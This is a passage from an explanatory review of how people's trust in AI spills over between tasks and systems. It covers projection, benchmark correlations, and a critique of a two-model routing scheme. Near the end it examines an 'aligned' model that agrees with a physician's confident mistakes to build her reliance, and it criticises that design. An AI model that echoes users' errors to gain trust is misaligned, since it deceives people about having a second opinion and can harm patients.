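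### Spillover between separate systems

A person may also hold one AI's mistakes against another. Keller and Rice's drone experiment, with its two gauges and two automated aids, was an early example. Biswas and colleagues (2026) describe two recent ones. In one, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people work with several algorithms on tasks such as forecasting and categorising, and found that one algorithm's bad performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. They call this the "one bad apple" effect and attribute it partly to people's sense of how effective humans and AI are together.

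Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) found something similar in moral judgements. After seeing one AI behave harmfully in a simulated task, participants became more distrustful of AI in general. They generalised less from one person's bad behaviour to other people.

If this is common, a complementary AI could lose users because of other systems' errors, and a company could not fully protect one product by keeping it separate from a worse one. But people don't always lose trust in one system because of another's errors. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, faults in one room didn't reduce trust in the other rooms as long as each room had its own voice.

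## Is it a mistake to judge an AI in one domain by its work in another?

Generalising from one task to another is usually sensible. If a colleague solves a hard physics problem, she can probably manage algebra too, but her skill at physics isn't evidence that she can cook. Judging an AI in one domain by its work in another becomes a mistake when people's beliefs shift further than the evidence justifies, or when their behaviour shifts without a good reason. Whether it is a mistake therefore depends on how people generalise and on how closely an AI's abilities in different domains are correlated.

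### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalisation function" for the relationship between what people see and what they then expect. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including exams in law and mathematics, and puzzles that are hard for language models.

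When the researchers paired questions at random, participants usually left their estimates unchanged, roughly as choice independence requires. The researchers then searched for pairs that did change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would. Given one pair that had changed minds and one that had not, BERT identified the first 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the answer was correct was right 60% of the time. People's inferences therefore depend on what the questions are about. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change expectations about arithmetic.

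People changed their minds more often after a mistake than after a success. BERT predicted an average chance of change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately collected pairs of questions that change minds. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong one probably would. This is a problem for complementary AI, because it makes its mistakes on things its user finds easy.

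Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how users' generalising can make a better model less useful. A weak model can do only arithmetic. A stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The weak model's user soon learns to give it only arithmetic, so its answers are always right. The stronger model's user concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

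To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of what people would expect with the answers of eight models: Alpaca, three versions of Llama-2, Mistral, StripedHyena, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they counted misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Alpaca scored lowest at 0.466. When they counted misplaced confidence 99 times as heavily, as might suit medical advice, Alpaca scored highest at 0.392 and GPT-4 lowest at 0.379.

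Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes matter a lot, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap between first and last place is only 0.013 and nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model. When mistakes are weighted this heavily, the score mostly reflects how much confidence people would have in a model's wrong answers, which was a little over 60% for all eight models. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers than the small models, but the score doesn't reflect this because it is divided by a total that grows with the number of wrong answers. A more cautious reading is that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its remaining mistakes easier to anticipate.

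### Expecting AI to fail where people fail

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for misjudgements like these. They argue that people expect AI to find hard whatever humans find hard, a habit they call human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person attributes to a task when an AI does it is

perceived difficulty = λ·(difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ)·(difficulty for the AI)

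where λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who considers only human difficulty. The person also assumes that a single underlying ability determines how well the AI does at every task in a field. A failure on an easy task then suggests very low ability, a success on a hard one suggests very high ability, and either changes what she expects everywhere else in the field.

Predicting how someone will do on hard problems from their work on easier ones works well for schoolchildren, since a pupil who can't add fractions probably can't solve quadratic equations. It did not work for ChatGPT 3.5, which Dreyfuss and Raux tested in August 2023 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

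Before seeing ChatGPT solve any of the problems, the 911 participants who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest ones and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They overrated it on problems people do well on and underrated it on problems people do badly on.

Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their estimate for another. The published regressions imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Complementary AI succeeds on some hard problems and fails on some easy ones, and by these figures the difficulty of its successes raises expectations more than the easiness of its failures lowers them. But all the estimates concerned hard problems, which may have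 made success on another hard problem seem especially relevant. The user must also be able to recognise a success on a hard problem.

Projection is particularly harmful with complementary AI, which is best used for some tasks and not others. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully (λ = 1) can never settle on partial use. If she gives the AI only hard problems and it does better than people, she concludes that it has more ability than they do, expects it to do better on easy problems too, and hands those over as well. If it does worse, she stops using it altogether, and she may never resume because she no longer sees any results that could correct her.

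The researchers tested a weaker version of this prediction with 117 people, who repeatedly chose whether a random person or an AI should solve a problem. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both grade-school and high-school problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 23% on high-school problems. After 60 practice choices with feedback, each participant made a final choice for each type of problem. Half the participants knew the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. The others knew it only as a "black box", which the researchers expected to reduce projection.

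| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both types of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Even with Morgan, more than half the participants chose partial use, so full projection describes an extreme case, not the typical person. The experiment was designed to detect overuse, and a third of Morgan's users did use it for easy problems because it had succeeded on hard ones. The finding about the best choice is less certain, because in an earlier run with 309 people the black box also reduced overuse but did not lead more people to choose best. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems people find hard, and they labelled the problems by school level in the second run.

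Their field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a library of answers people have already checked. It therefore fails mainly by answering the wrong question. The researchers took pairs of real failures that other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally understandable. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to put the seat, which is a mistake a person could make, or it might discuss brands of baby food.

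The 905 participants, all parents or people hoping to become parents, read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Those who saw the odder mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than those who saw the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. At the end, everyone could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, or only about 15 and 6 people.

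Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its accuracy can't justify the difference between their opinions. But a parent who doesn't know how Dewey works could reasonably take a baffling mistake as a sign of a poor chatbot, if poor chatbots make more such mistakes. So the experiment is better evidence of what lowers parents' trust than of any irrationality on their part.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) later tested how people react to easy and hard mistakes in a different task, generating diagrams. For their 577 participants, the AI made errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, on either easier or harder diagrams. Mistakes on the easier diagrams did not reduce use of the AI significantly more than mistakes on the harder ones, so the extra penalty for easy mistakes may be less general than the earlier experiments suggest.

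### When one domain is evidence about another

If an AI's abilities in two domains tend to go together, a bad result in one is a reason to expect less in the other. Suppose a user thinks a new AI will probably be right 75% of the time in both domains, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so anything from 65% to 85% would hardly surprise her. Let ρ be the correlation between the two accuracies across all the AIs that this one might turn out to be. If its accuracy in one domain proves to be a, her best estimate for the other becomes

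0.75 + ρ·(a − 0.75)

If the AI turns out to be right only 55% of the time in the first domain, her estimate for the second should fall by 4 points when ρ is 0.2 and by 14 points when ρ is 0.7, so she would be ignoring evidence if she didn't lower it at all.

Direct experience of the second domain should then gradually replace this indirect evidence. After n answers there, of which 75% are right, the share of the fall that should remain is

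(1/v) / (1/v + n/0.1875), where v = 0.01·(1 − ρ²)

Here v is her remaining uncertainty about the second domain, expressed as a variance, and 0.1875 is the variance of a single answer that has a 75% chance of being right.

| Correlation | Fall with no direct evidence | After 20 answers | After 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 points | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.7 | 14 points | 9 points | 2 points |

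At the higher correlation, most of the fall remains after 20 good answers. A user who is still wary after a few successes may therefore be reasoning well, but her wariness is hard to justify after a couple of hundred.

A lower estimate of the AI's accuracy doesn't always mean a person should stop using it. A general practitioner who gets 60% of rare illnesses right should still use the AI for them after her estimate falls 14 points to 61%, because that is slightly better than she can do alone. A colleague who gets 65% right should stop using it for rare illnesses. If the colleague then saw it get 15 out of 20 right, she should start again, since her estimate would be back up to about 66%.

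These figures are for a user who knows exactly how accurate the AI is in the first domain. A single wrong answer is much weaker evidence. It should lower her estimate of the AI's accuracy in that domain by 4 points, and her estimate for the other by less than 3 points even if ρ is 0.7. Single results from AI agents are especially unreliable evidence. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* describes a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues of 14 leading models, in which accuracy had improved greatly between generations but consistency between repeated runs had barely improved.

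### How closely language models' abilities go together

The research group Epoch AI collects models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a typical correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on two benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 when both benchmarks are in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they are in different categories. A model that does well at one kind of task therefore tends to do well at others, about as strongly as in the second row of the table above.

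Researchers also use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that can account for many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related method on 19 models and five benchmarks and found 90%. He puts the figure for human intelligence tests at 40% to 60%. The expectation that an AI's abilities go together is therefore supported by data on AI models as well as on humans.

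Other analyses find a weaker general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one study of 29 models that found three separate abilities (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning) and an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. In another study, a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests, since a factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests measure. Models will look more uniform on a set of mostly exam questions than on one that also includes driving a car or looking after a child.

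Some unevenness also remains after accounting for the general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that scores on two knowledge tests were more closely correlated than general ability would predict, while scores on a test of following instructions and a test of multi-step reasoning were slightly less correlated than it would predict. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main factor explains only about half the variation in scores. A second, much smaller factor separates models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 fell so consistently at one end that Epoch AI named the factor after them.

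### From many models to one

These correlations describe differences between models, but a user usually wants to know about the one she is using. Much of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart in age will rank in the same order on almost any test.

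A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's score in each domain is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill for that domain. The correlation between two domains is then

ρ = G² / (G² + S²)

where G is the standard deviation of general ability across models and S that of the separate skills. If S is 10 points and general ability varies by 15 points across several years of models, ρ is about 0.7. Among the leading models of a single year, general ability might vary by only 5 points, which gives a ρ of 0.2. Someone who knows that she is using a current model should therefore apply something closer to the lower figure, because the model's age has already told her most of what she could have learned from its general ability.

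Krakauer's results fit this reasoning. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among those released in the following months, and 0.43 among the reasoning models that came after. But the last group contained only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change statistically. Correlations also fall when models approach the maximum score on a test, because their scores then vary little.

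Even a high correlation among similar models would not show why their scores on different tasks rise and fall together. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark results. In a "deep" world, one ability governs many seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. A model in the contingent world may fail at one task because its developer neglected it, so the failure is little evidence of how the model will do at others. Epoch AI regards the Claude factor as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

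A correlation across models also doesn't show how hard each task is for models in general. If every model scored 40 points lower at counting than at addition, the correlation between the two tasks would be the same as if they had scored equally well at both. Such gaps are common. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 language models tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. The models averaged 100% at addition but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which people find less demanding than addition. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on reasoning about other people's minds. Models averaged between 30% and 80% on some tasks where human experts agreed on over 90% of the answers, and below 30% on questions about perception, where the experts agreed every time. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* had the same problem putting people and AI on one scale, because some benchmarks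 are trivial for people and hard for models.

A failure that the user expected should not change her estimate of the AI's ability in other domains. In the formula for the worked example, the estimate for the second domain moves in proportion to a − 0.75, the difference between the AI's result and what the user expected. Suppose a user assumes that any competent system can count zeros and expects 95%, but the AI manages 50%. At a correlation of 0.7, and with equal uncertainty about both tasks, she would cut her estimate for the second domain by about 32 points. A user who knew that models typically get about half of these grids right would not change hers. Both users may assume the same correlation between the AI's abilities. The first goes badly wrong, despite reasoning soundly from her expectation, because she judged the task's difficulty for the AI by its difficulty for people.

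It can also be a mistake to ignore an AI's failures in another domain. If every model invented references at the same rate in both law and medicine, a comparison across models would show no correlation between the two domains, because the models would not differ. But a user who didn't know about this problem and caught an invented court case would be right to start checking medical references. A failure in one domain is relevant to another if its cause could operate in both. Users can rarely see the cause, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI that is excellent on average may still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

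### When spillover is an error

The crop experiment by Erlei and colleagues is the clearest case of a mistake, because the AI's errors on one crop had nothing to do with its work on the other. Participants could not be sure of that, but they had seen 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop, which was enough to judge each crop separately. If noise is constant, 30 rounds are enough to estimate the average error of an AI with the right formula to within about half a unit, and participants' own errors on the easy crop were 5 or 6 units larger than the AI's. The AI's failures on the hard crop therefore gave them no reason to delegate the easy one less.

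In the image experiment by Pareek and colleagues, by contrast, the AI became less accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Each block of ten images contained five of each kind, and the AI labelled eight correctly in the first block but only two in the second. Whichever images it got wrong, it must have been right about at least three of the five unfamiliar ones in the first block and at most two in the second, and the same is true of the familiar ones. Participants who used the familiar images as a guide to the rest were using the best evidence they had, so their loss of reliance was spillover but hardly a failure of judgement.

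In the advertisement study, poor drafts in Spanish gave writers some reason to doubt the English ones, since the same model produced both. But writers could have checked the English drafts in a minute or two, and when direct evidence is that quick to get, it is a mistake to act on indirect evidence alone.

Biswas and colleagues set a stricter standard in their 2026 experiment, assuming that rational users would reset their beliefs when they change tasks. By the reasoning above, this is right only if the AI's performance on one task carries no information about the next. Their participants' starting estimates moved by 0.088 points for each point of accuracy in the previous task. After ten trials, a user with the expectations in the worked example should move by about 0.35 points multiplied by the correlation, so a correlation of roughly 0.25, close to the lower figure for current models, would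 justify a shift of 0.088. The scripted AI had no real abilities to be correlated, but participants could not know this, and their expectations at the start of each task seem about as cautious as they should have been. They departed much more clearly from Bayes' rule during each task, when they revised those expectations only half as fast as it required.

Another test is whether the order of the evidence changes people's conclusions. Under Bayes' rule, people who start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence should reach the same conclusion whatever order it comes in. If those who saw the AI's flu errors last end up trusting it less with rare illnesses than those who saw them first, at least one group has made a mistake, even if the true correlation is unknown. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave the most recent evidence too much weight. A bad result immediately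 before a choice may therefore reduce trust more than the same result a week earlier.

### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken choices

Someone deciding whether to delegate to an AI has to estimate its accuracy and compare it with her own. The AI's work in another domain can affect either step. For example, two general practitioners might both stop using a complementary aid for rare illnesses after it makes mistakes on flu, even though it gets 85% of rare cases right and each of them gets 60%. One now believes that it gets only 55% right, so her choice is sensible but based on a false belief. The other has studied its record and still expects 85%, but she won't use it for rare illnesses because of its mistakes on flu, so her belief is accurate but her way of choosing is wrong.

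Both patterns appear in the experiments. In the crop experiment under rare noise, people delegated the easy crop to the substitute AI less, although their estimates of its accuracy there hardly changed. This suggests that therule they used to choose had changed, rather than their beliefs. In Dreyfuss and Raux's work, beliefs did differ, as people who used Morgan expected a stronger link between its results on easy and hard problems than people who used the black box did.

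Changing behaviour without changing stated beliefs isn't always irrational. Researchers usually ask about average accuracy, but a physician may worry more about the worst case. After seeing an AI make an absurd mistake on flu, she might still expect it to be right about 85% of rare illnesses but suspect that its remaining errors will be dangerous. Avoiding the AI could then be prudent. This justification is weaker in the crop experiment, because the bonus fell by the same amount for every unit of error.

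The two mistakes also do harm under different conditions. A mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy changes the decision only if it moves the estimate past the user's own accuracy. If flu errors led the physician to underrate the aid by 20 points, she would put it at 65% on rare illnesses, still above her own 60%, and should keep using it. But if a substitute aid is right about 95% of common illnesses and she gets 90% of those right herself, underrating it by only 6 points would make her drop it. A faulty rule of choice can do harm without any error in the estimate, since a physician who refuses on principle to use the aid loses its full advantage however well she knows its record.

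## How much of the benefit is lost when people judge the AI as a whole?

The benefit lost to spillover is the change in reliance multiplied by the AI's advantage over the person. In the two-crop experiment by Erlei and colleagues, this loss was small for the complementary AI. Amin and colleagues propose a rule that ties reliance to agreement. Under that rule, the loss would be much larger, enough in some cases to cancel the complementary AI's lead. They also propose a remedy, but live experiments give reason to doubt the rule it relies on.

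### The cost in the two-crop experiment

Under constant noise, people with the complementary AI misjudged the hard crop by 12.68 units on average, and the AI misjudged it by 2.54. If people delegate a share d of these predictions, the expected error is

(1 − d)·12.68 + d·2.54 = 12.68 − 10.14·d

People with the complementary AI delegated 73% of hard-crop predictions, which gives an error of about 5.3. If they had delegated 78%, as people with the all-round AI did, the error would have been about 4.8. Spillover therefore added about half a unit of error, which would lower the bonus by less than 4 pence if a hard-crop prediction decided it. Full delegation would have brought the error down to 2.5. Ordinary reluctance to delegate, which also kept people from delegating 22% of hard-crop predictions to the all-round AI, added about 2.2 units, more than four times as much as spillover.

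Even the half-unit loss is uncertain, since the 95% range for the fall in delegation corresponds to anything from a loss of 1.3 units to a gain of 0.3. Under rare noise, the contrast effect raised delegation from 71% to 82%, which cut the expected error from 5.7 to 4.5. Averaged over both kinds of noise, the complementary AI's errors on the easy crop slightly improved results on the hard one.

The 11-point fall in delegation of the easy crop to the substitute AI led to a larger loss, of 0.6 to 0.7 units. People lost between a fifth and a quarter of what they would otherwise have gained on that crop, compared with about 6% for the complementary AI under constant noise.

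These calculations assume that people who delegated would have made the same errors as people who didn't. The average error of 12.68 includes delegated rounds, but the error added by spillover depends on which people changed their minds. Participants' errors had a standard deviation of about 5 units. Spillover added 0.3 units of error if the people put off by the AI were one standard deviation better than average at predicting, and 0.8 units if they were one standard deviation worse.

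Suppose participants had judged the AI as a whole, delegating about as many predictions in total but dividing them equally between the crops. The table uses the constant-noise figures to show how this would have changed the benefit.

| Share delegated to the complementary AI | Error, easy crop | Error, hard crop | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| 50% of each crop | 11.4 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
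| 28% of easy, 73% of hard (actual) | 10.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 28% of easy, 78% of hard (no spillover to the hard crop) | 10.3 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| All of hard, none of easy | 8.9 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The AI reduced the mean error by 3.0 units. If people had made a single judgement of the AI for both crops, the reduction would have been only 1.3 units, so more than half of the benefit came from judging it separately for each crop. The spillover that actually occurred lowered the benefit only from 3.3 to 3.0.

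Delegating 28% of the easy-crop predictions also increased the error on that crop, by 1.4 units according to the same arithmetic. This is an overestimate, because people who predicted worse than the AI delegated more often than the rest. Some people may have used the AI for the easy crop because it did so well on the hard one. The experiment can't show how many did, because none of its AIs was bad at both crops.

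### If reliance depends on agreement

Under the rule proposed by Amin and colleagues, a person who is unsure follows the AI as often as it agreed with her when she was confident. Let δ be the rate at which it disagreed with her in confident cases, and let e_H and e_A be her error rate and the AI's in the cases where she is unsure. She follows the AI in a share 1 − δ of those cases, so the team's error in them is

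(1 − δ)·e_A + δ·e_H = e_A + δ·(e_H − e_A)

The team's total loss also includes her own errors in cases where she is confident, which the AI can't change because she ignores its advice there. A developer can therefore reduce the loss by making the AI more accurate where she is unsure or by making it agree with her more where she is confident.

Suppose she gets 40% of the unsure cases wrong. A complementary AI gets only 10% of them wrong but disagrees with her in 40% of confident cases. The team's error in the unsure cases is then

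0.10 + 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.22

A second AI gets 20% of the unsure cases wrong but disagrees with her in only 5% of confident cases, which gives

0.20 + 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.21

The second AI is a slightly better partner, although it makes twice as many mistakes where she needs help. If she had followed each AI's advice whenever she was unsure, the complementary AI would have led by 10 points. Disagreement lowers the complementary AI's result by 12 points and the second AI's by only 1. The complementary AI would lead if it disagreed with her in fewer than about 37% of the cases where she is confident.

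### Why one model may have to compromise

Ideally, one AI would be accurate where the person is unsure and agree with her where she is confident. Amin and colleagues argue that a single model often can't do both, and illustrate the problem with invented college applicants. Each has a grade average and a test score, both between 0 and 1. The admissions staff judge privileged applicants with confidence. For these applicants, the test score counts for 75% of the correct decision and grades for 25%. For underprivileged applicants, the weights are reversed. An applicant needs a weighted total of at least 0.5 to merit admission.

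An applicant with a test score of 0.9 and grades of 0.3 has a total of 0.75 if privileged, and should be admitted, but 0.45 if not, and should be rejected. A model that uses only the test score and grades must give the same answer in both cases. If its answers are more accurate for privileged applicants, they will match the staff's decisions more often, but the model will make more mistakes in the group where the staff need help.

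The trade-off theorem describes how much such a compromise raises the model's error in unsure cases for each unit of disagreement it removes from confident ones. As the model approaches its best possible agreement with the person, further adjustment removes very little disagreement but still moves the model away from what the unsure cases require, so the added error per unit rises without limit. The proof applies only to simple models trained with a standard loss function, and only where the two goals conflict.

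More of the benefit is also lost if the person is often wrong when she feels confident. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and her errors and the AI's are unrelated. If she is right in 90% of the cases where she feels confident, correcting 10 of the AI's errors in those cases removes 9 disagreements and adds 1, on average, so the two disagree in 8 fewer cases. If she is right in 75%, they disagree in only 5 fewer. At 50%, correcting the AI's errors doesn't reduce disagreement at all.

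However, the conflict in the admissions example arises because the single model has no information about which group an applicant belongs to. With that information and enough flexibility to use it, one model could apply different weights to each group. The theorem therefore describes a limit on restricted models, and the same conflict may not arise for a large model that can recognise both kinds of case.

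### Switching between two models

The proposed remedy is to train two models and show the person advice from only one in each case. The aligned model learns to reproduce her answers in cases where she is confident, so "aligned" here means only that it agrees with her. The complementary model learns the correct answers in cases where she is unsure.

An ideal router would choose the model based on how confident the person was. A system can rarely observe that confidence, so Amin and colleagues use a rule they call the Rational Routing Shortcut. The aligned model estimates how likely it is to match the person, the complementary model estimates how likely it is to be right, and the system shows the answer from the model with the higher estimate. For a picture of a petrol pump, the aligned model's estimate might be 95% and the complementary model's 60%, so the person sees the aligned model's answer.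 For an obscure dog breed, the estimates might be reversed.

They prove that the shortcut does almost as well as the ideal router, but the proof assumes that the aligned model is always the more confident one when the person is confident. That assumption is a good part of why the routing works.

In the worked example, combining the complementary model's 10% error with a disagreement rate of only 5% would give

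0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.115

which is about half the error with either single AI. The simulation with everyday objects and dog breeds produced a smaller improvement:

| AI | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, ideal router | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

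The paper reports an improvement of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the model trained for the team. These are relative figures, equal to 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

With the ideal router, people get the same advice in unsure cases as they do from the complementary AI alone. The 4.8-point difference between those two rows therefore comes entirely from people relying on that advice more. If the rule is true, disagreement reduces the benefit of complementary AI by that amount. The aligned model would add nothing if reliance didn't depend on agreement.

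No live participants used the switching system, so its reported gains depend on the rule being true.

The switching system is also 7.5 points more accurate alone than with its simulated users, so by the paper's figures, people would do best to let it classify every picture. The researchers stopped training each model when it reached roughly human accuracy, about 65%, to leave room for people to contribute. A standard model trained for longer might have recognised the objects and the dogs well enough to make switching unnecessary.

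The expected gain also depends on the mix of work. The minimum gain that Amin and colleagues prove is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common. If nine in ten cases are confident, it falls to 36% of that level, other things being equal. A specialist who mostly does work she is good at would have less to gain from two models.

### Do people rely on an AI because it agrees with them?

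The rule draws on experiments in Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021). Online workers read descriptions of real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 dates that a pilot study had shown most people judge confidently. The model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. The researchers kept its accuracy at 70% in every group, so only agreement varied. Everyone then saw the same 10 difficult dates with the same model predictions. Participants never learned whether they or the model had been right.

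People whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to switch to its answer on the difficult dates, even when that answer was wrong. They also rated the model as more accurate and more competent, although it was equally accurate in every group. Without feedback, people judged the model's accuracy by how often it agreed with them when they were confident.

The effect was smaller than the rule implies, though. The model agreed with participants' first answers 45% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest, so the rule predicts a 45-point difference in how often participants followed the model when unsure. The observed difference was 0.49 standard deviations, which is at most about 25 points and probably less, because the standard deviation of a share can't be much more than 50 points.

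The second experiment, with 466 people, was the same except that participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates, either 50% or 80%, before they saw the difficult ones. People relied on the model more when the figure was 80%, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a clear effect. Among people given the 80% figure, those who had agreed with the model less seemed to rely on it more, although that difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that someone who often disagrees with an accurate model may start to doubt her own judgement. The same reasoning could contribute to a contrast effect.

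A third experiment varied how confident people were both when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Disagreeing with the model when confident reduced people's reliance on it if they had also agreed with it when confident, but had no detectable effect if they had agreed mostly when unsure. The rule does not account for this interaction. This result is less certain than the others, because the researchers dropped about a quarter of the 402 participants to make levels of agreement comparable between groups.

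The two-crop experiment also fits the rule poorly. Under constant noise, the complementary AI was badly wrong about the easy crop in half of all rounds. If that counts as disagreement, the rule predicts that people would delegate the hard crop at most 50% of the time, but they delegated it 73% of the time. Under rare noise, the AI made a systematic error in every round, and people delegated the hard crop 82% of the time. The comparison is rough, because two numerical predictions can be close without matching. But these participants had seen the correct answers during training, and in the speed-dating experiments even one overall accuracy figure weakened the effect of agreement.

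A live test of complementary AI gives a more direct comparison because it used the same collection of object and dog images as the later simulation. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin trained a model to give more weight to images that people classify with less confidence. They then had 130 people classify 18 images each with help from either this model or a standard one. The figures for people alone come from a separate pilot study with different images.

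| | People alone | Standard AI | Complementary AI | Team with standard AI | Team with complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The complementary AI got more than a third of the objects wrong, but its team still did 7 points better overall. In the simulation, where reliance followed the rule, the lead was less than 1 point. The two studies used separately trained models, and the simulated complementary AI was less accurate, which could explain some of the difference.

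Dividing each team's improvement on dogs by the AI's advantage gives a rough estimate of reliance, which is 60% with the standard AI and 72% with the complementary one. Under the rule, reliance on the complementary AI would be about 20 points lower than on the standard one, because that AI contradicted people much more often on objects. These estimates are too imprecise to show that reliance rose, but they give no sign of a large fall. Distrust might still have built up if people had seen more than 18 images.

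The rule probably describes some people who never learn whether the AI was right, though it seems to exaggerate the loss even for them. When people can see the AI's record, the evidence suggests they lose much less of the benefit, and sometimes none.

### Agreeing with people when they are wrong

The aligned model learns from people's answers, right or wrong. If a general practitioner is right in 90% of the cases she feels sure about, a model that imitates her perfectly would confirm her mistakes in the other 10%. According to the rule, this does no harm, because she would have ignored any advice in those cases. Its agreement even helps her other patients, because it makes her more willing to follow the complementary model when she is unsure.

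But people do seem to use advice when they are fairly confident. For the half of the images that people were predicted to find easier, Mahmood and colleagues report an accuracy of 72% for people alone, 81% with the standard AI and 85% with the complementary one. The 72% figure again comes from the pilot study, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If any of the improvement is real, an AI that merely repeated people's answers would not have produced it.

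The worked example shows roughly how much accuracy the team would lose in unsure cases if the system were honest in confident ones. Suppose that, in confident cases, the system used a model that was always right instead of one that copied her. It would disagree with her in 10% of those cases, and under the rule her reliance in unsure cases would fall from 100% to 90%. The team's error in unsure cases would then rise from 10% to 13%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, she would offset this loss by accepting the AI's corrections to 3 of the 10 mistakes she makes in every 100 confident cases.

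An AI that copies a person's mistakes also does harm that team accuracy doesn't measure. The person may take the AI's agreement for a second opinion when it only repeats her own. A physician who is wrongly sure that a patient has flu might then skip a test she would otherwise have ordered.

This trust is also a poor guide to whether she should follow the complementary model's advice. The two models learn separately, so the aligned model's agreement with her on flu is no evidence of the complementary model's skill with rare illnesses. If the complementary model got 50% of the unsure cases wrong, compared with her own 40%, she would still follow it just as readily because of the frequent agreement elsewhere. At a disagreement rate of 5%, the team would get 49.5% of those cases wrong, almost 10 percentage points more than she would alone.

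Lu and Yin suggest the narrower aim of maximising agreement where people are both confident and correct, and explaining the AI's reasons when it contradicts them. They warn that using knowledge of human behaviour to push people into blind reliance would be unethical and even dangerous. In medicine, at least, it is hard to defend an AI copying a physician's confident mistake to gain her trust, because she most needs a different answer when she is wrong and has no doubts.

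## What helps people rely on an AI only where it is better?

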